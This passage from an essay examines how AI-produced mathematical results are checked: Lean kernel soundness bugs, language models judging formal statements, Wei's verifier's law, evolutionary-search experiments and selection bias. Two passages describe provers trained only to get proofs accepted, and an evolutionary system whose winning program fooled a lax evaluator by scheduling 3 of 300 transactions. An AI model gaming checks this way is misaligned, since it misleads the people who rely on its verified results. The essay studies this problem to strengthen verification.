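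Comparison tools close most of these gaps. A user of Comparator, the official tool, supplies the submitted solution, a list of permitted axioms and a trusted file containing the theorem. Lean's documentation shows how to name the theorems that must match and how to switch on nanoda as a second kernel. Comparator also writes the solution out as text before checking it, which protected it from a malformed number that, according to a Lean Zulip post, got past two other checking tools. But two of the five soundness bugs fixed in version 4.33.0 could get past Comparator unless the user had switched on a second kernel.

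A second kernel helps most when it is written from scratch. Lean4lean, another alternative kernel, shared the Collatz bug because its handling of such definitions was copied from the official kernel.

Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. For validation purposes, proofs from a prover trained only to get them accepted count as malicious, whatever its developers intend. A forum member therefore advised laboratories to use the safest available checks during training, not just on the final results.

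### Can a program check the meaning?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare formal statements with the originals. They chose 92 problems, most of them from reports of known errors, and asked about six kinds of error in each, for 552 judgments. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Given its overall accuracy of 54.6%, it must have caught about 77 errors, missed about eight and raised more than 240 false alarms.

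The model did best when the Lean version left out a condition or used the wrong definition. It did much worse when it had to decide whether an unusual encoding still had the right meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, this test suggests that a language model finding no errors is weak evidence that the Lean version is correct.

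Models answer narrower questions more reliably. When a checker warned of a problem such as possible division by zero, Gemini 3.0 Flash was 83% accurate at judging from the surrounding code whether the problem was real. On ProverBench, this kind of filtering removed 35% of the warnings without losing any confirmed errors.

Proving every problem in a benchmark is a stricter test, because a false statement has no proof. Rute believes Harmonic did this privately for its version of miniF2F, and the automatic checkers later found no certified faults in it. Nobody can do the same for a list of open problems, so people still have to read those statements and the definitions behind them.

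## Does progress follow the cost of checking?

When people have to read a formal statement before they can trust its proof, checking becomes slow and laborious again. How much this holds back automated discovery depends on whether easy checking has driven its progress. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a law that implies it has. According to his *verifier's law*, the easier it is to verify the answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

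Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks a solution's quality, and a check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size.

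As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers rarely use benchmarks that are hard to verify, we can't tell from past benchmark results how fast AI would have improved on such tasks.

### What the claim predicts

The law combines several properties that can vary separately. *Cost* is the computing a check uses, and *speed* is how long the search waits for the result. Con-leche's check of the Riemann hypothesis proof used about three and a half hours of processor time but took just over three minutes, because 64 threads shared the work. *Accuracy* is how rarely the verifier passes a wrong candidate or rejects a right one. *Smoothness* is whether the score improves as candidates get closer to a solution.

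Factoring shows why it matters whether a score improves smoothly as guesses get closer to a solution. A single division checks a proposed factor quickly and without error, but a guess that just misses a factor looks no better than any other wrong guess. A score can also rise without any real progress, as it did in the search for bijections.

The second part of Wei's law is hard to refute, because anyone can say that an unsolved problem is unsolvable or that AI needs more time. A testable version is that, with the same generator, problem and budget, a search finds more when each check uses less of the budget. It would count against this version if a much less demanding check made no difference. For whole fields, the claim would be that the same generator solves a larger share of problems whose solutions take few resources to check than of equally hard problems whose solutions take many, and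 equal shares would count against it.

Under the formula for the number of tries, N = B / (g + v), a faster check helps only if checking takes up much of the total time. If a language model needs 10 seconds to write a candidate, slowing the check from a thousandth of a second to one second cuts one machine's daily tries only from 8,639 to 7,855. A 100-second check cuts them to 785.

### What the experiments varied

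When checking became faster in the past, other things usually changed too. Massalin's faster test was also less accurate, and Koza's group changed its methods as its computers improved. The case that best isolates the effect of faster checking is the verifier that Nagda and colleagues made 10,000 times faster for their MAX-4-CUT search. One machine could check about nine gadgets a day with the old version and about 86,000 with the new one. They did not report a comparable search with the slow verifier, but checking nine gadgets a day would have allowed very little searching.

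Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one problem with 2 to 20 parallel threads. With more threads, it found good constructions sooner but used more computing in total. The number of threads changed how many candidates the system could handle at once, but not how much computing each check took. They also compared two language models, which changed only the generator. On the easier problem, the cheaper model cost about 7% to 13% as much in total as the stronger one.

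In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether evolutionary search was worth the extra tokens it uses. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes. They replayed the logs of 600 runs in which three evolutionary systems had worked on five tasks with the same small model, GPT-5 mini. For comparison, the model also wrote 8,000 programs per task independently, each from the task description alone. Researchers usually give both methods the same number of candidates, but an evolved candidate uses more tokens because its prompt includes earlier programs. Oved and colleagues therefore compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens.

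| Task | Tokens per evolved candidate, compared with an independent one | Best evolved score divided by best independent score, at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible (Heilbronn's problem) | 6.0 times | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Sending data to several cloud regions cheaply | 5.8 times | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 4.6 times | 1.01 to 1.04 |
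| Scheduling database transactions | 7.2 times | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling work for language models | 4.8 times | 1.00 |

Evolution had a clear advantage only on Heilbronn's problem, where Oved and colleagues found that a good program kept improving with further edits. The advantage may be somewhat larger than the table shows, because the evolved scores were still rising when the independent programs ran out.

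The accuracy of the check had a much larger effect on one result. One evolutionary system seemed five times better than independent sampling at scheduling transactions until Oved and colleagues reran the winning programs. The evaluator had accepted the system's best program even though it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When the researchers required programs to schedule all 300, the advantage fell to 2%.

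Counting tokens leaves out the compute used for checking, which could change the ranking. Suppose an evolved candidate takes six units of compute to write and an independent one takes one. If checking takes no compute, the same total allows six times as many independent candidates. If each check takes ten units, the totals per candidate are 16 and 11, and the same compute allows only about 1.45 times as many. Checks that take more compute therefore favor a method that puts more work into each candidate.

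In the evolutionary runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the most common edits changed numerical settings, but an edit was more likely to raise the score if it brought in an outside library, made the program faster or changed the overall approach. The success of the speed edits fits the idea that fast checks help, because a faster program can test more objects before its time runs out. This is only weak evidence, since some of the tasks were programming contests, where speed can help in other ways.

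Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues came closest to comparing answers with and without a check, in a November 2026 experiment on the 120 puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after an unstated change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. In one version, a language model gave the changed grid directly, so there was nothing to test in advance. In the other, it wrote a program to make the change, and a computer could test that program on the examples.

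At its largest budget, the model solved 93 puzzles by answering directly, compared with 68 for the best method that used programs. Direct answers also needed fewer model calls, scoring about as well with about 1.4 per puzzle as evolved programs did with 5.2. One reason is that the check tested programs only on the examples. On 106 puzzles, the search found a program that reproduced every example, but on at least 38 of them the submitted programs failed on the new grid.

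The check was still useful for choosing and improving programs. With the same number of model calls, evolving two programs the model had already written solved about nine more puzzles than submitting them unchanged. Stopping once two suitable programs had passed the check saved up to half of the allowed calls. Evolution without any programs from the model solved no puzzles. The experiment can't isolate the value of a check, because writing a working program is harder than filling in a grid.

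None of these experiments varied how long a check took while keeping its accuracy the same. A simple test would be to add a delay to an existing evaluator, so that the same check takes 1, 10 or 100 seconds, and give every run the same total time.

### Stronger models behind the same check

Researchers have varied the generator while keeping the check fixed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models on 68 open problems, with the same Lean check and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI later retried the same problems with varied setups, and the results make luck a less likely explanation for this difference. Counting the original attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved those two problems in all ten tries, at less than $300 each. The other models had failed all eight of their attempts at the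 two problems.

All 68 problems were open in August. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark. Checking a Lean proof had not become much easier in those two months, so stronger models and larger budgets more likely explain the progress.

Lean can also give the generator much more work. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its proof was 18 pages long, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines were needed to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite. The work of a formal check includes writing the proof in a form that the kernel can read, even though the kernel may then need little compute to check it.

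On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal general-purpose model produced the results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000.

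The papers present full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42%. For the rest, other mathematicians have to check an argument written in ordinary mathematical language. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. One of the largest results, which has a Lean proof, showed that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded it six weeks later.

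These results favor the view that stronger generators matter more than easy checks during the search. But OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten proofs, so outsiders don't know how often the model tested its ideas with programs.

They also do not refute Wei's law, which is about training. A model can learn to reason on problems whose answers a program can check, then apply that skill to problems that no program can check. If OpenAI's model learned this way, easy checks helped produce the stronger generator, and the two explanations do not really conflict. AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean accepted, which shows that the first step is possible.

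### Are AI's results mostly counterexamples?

If AI did best where checking took the least effort, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results, because a counterexample is a single object that a program can often check exactly.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. OpenAI's collection has a similar share, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results.

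Counterexamples are not overrepresented among AI's recent successes. This is evidence against the idea that AI succeeds mainly by guessing objects and testing them. It is weaker evidence about whether progress depends on how much work checking takes, because some counterexamples take a lot of work to check, such as the infinite family of polytopes that disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, while a general proof written in Lean can take only minutes to check. A better comparison would record how much work each check took.

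### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change. Wei had similarly predicted that AI would be much stronger at tasks that are easy to verify.

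The new mathematical results do not test this view, because even a proof in ordinary language is either right or wrong, and experts can usually agree which. They do show that a task can be verifiable without a quick, automatic check. A better test would use tasks like proposing a new diet, one of Wei's examples. Someone can describe a diet in a sentence, but evaluating it takes years.

The gap is hard to measure for the same reason that open-ended tasks are hard to train for. To show that AI improves slowly at these tasks, researchers need to score the answers reliably, and a task that can be scored reliably is already partly verifiable. If judges disagree a lot, their ratings can hide real improvement, so some of the apparent gap may come from poor measurement.

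Wei notes that work done in advance can make later answers easier to verify, as when someone writes an answer key or a good set of test cases. The definitions in mathlib do the same for mathematics. After people have spent months or years on this groundwork, a program can check solutions that only experts could judge before.

### Which problems people try

People prefer to give AI problems whose answers they can easily check, which can make easy checking look more important than it is. Suppose a model solves 5% of problems, no matter how hard the answers are to check. If researchers try it on 1,000 problems that are easy to check and 100 that are hard to check, they will announce about 50 solutions of the first kind and five of the second, only because they tried ten times as many of the first.

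This kind of selection is common. Epoch AI chose the open problems in its *FrontierMath* collection so that a program could check a solution. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set AI agents to work on mathematics, listed 57,410 open problems, of which only 1,939 (3.4%) had a Lean statement that an agent could start from. By August 2026, AI's greatest mathematical successes had come on Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Those problems had a public catalog, and many already had Lean statements.

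Failures are often missing from the record too, as Terence Tao has warned. Adamczewski and Bloom cite his further complaint that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the computing used and the help mathematicians gave.

One way to reduce the bias is to count solved problems on lists that people drew up for other reasons. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) did this in August with several well-known lists, including Hilbert's problems and the Millennium problems, and found three problems that AI had helped solve that year. djbinder's ranking by mentions also doesn't take into account how easy an answer is to check, and it shows a far larger jump. Neither count shows which problems people tried and failed to solve.

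OpenAI did disclose that its model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so the model produced results on about 9% of them. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000 at the price Leech and colleagues estimate. They also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. A success rate means little unless we know which problems the model tried and how much computing it used.

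A full list of the 4,000 problems would allow a much better test. Mathematicians who did not know the outcomes could rate how hard each problem was and how much work it would take to check a solution. They could then compare the success rates of equally hard problems, all attempted by the same model.
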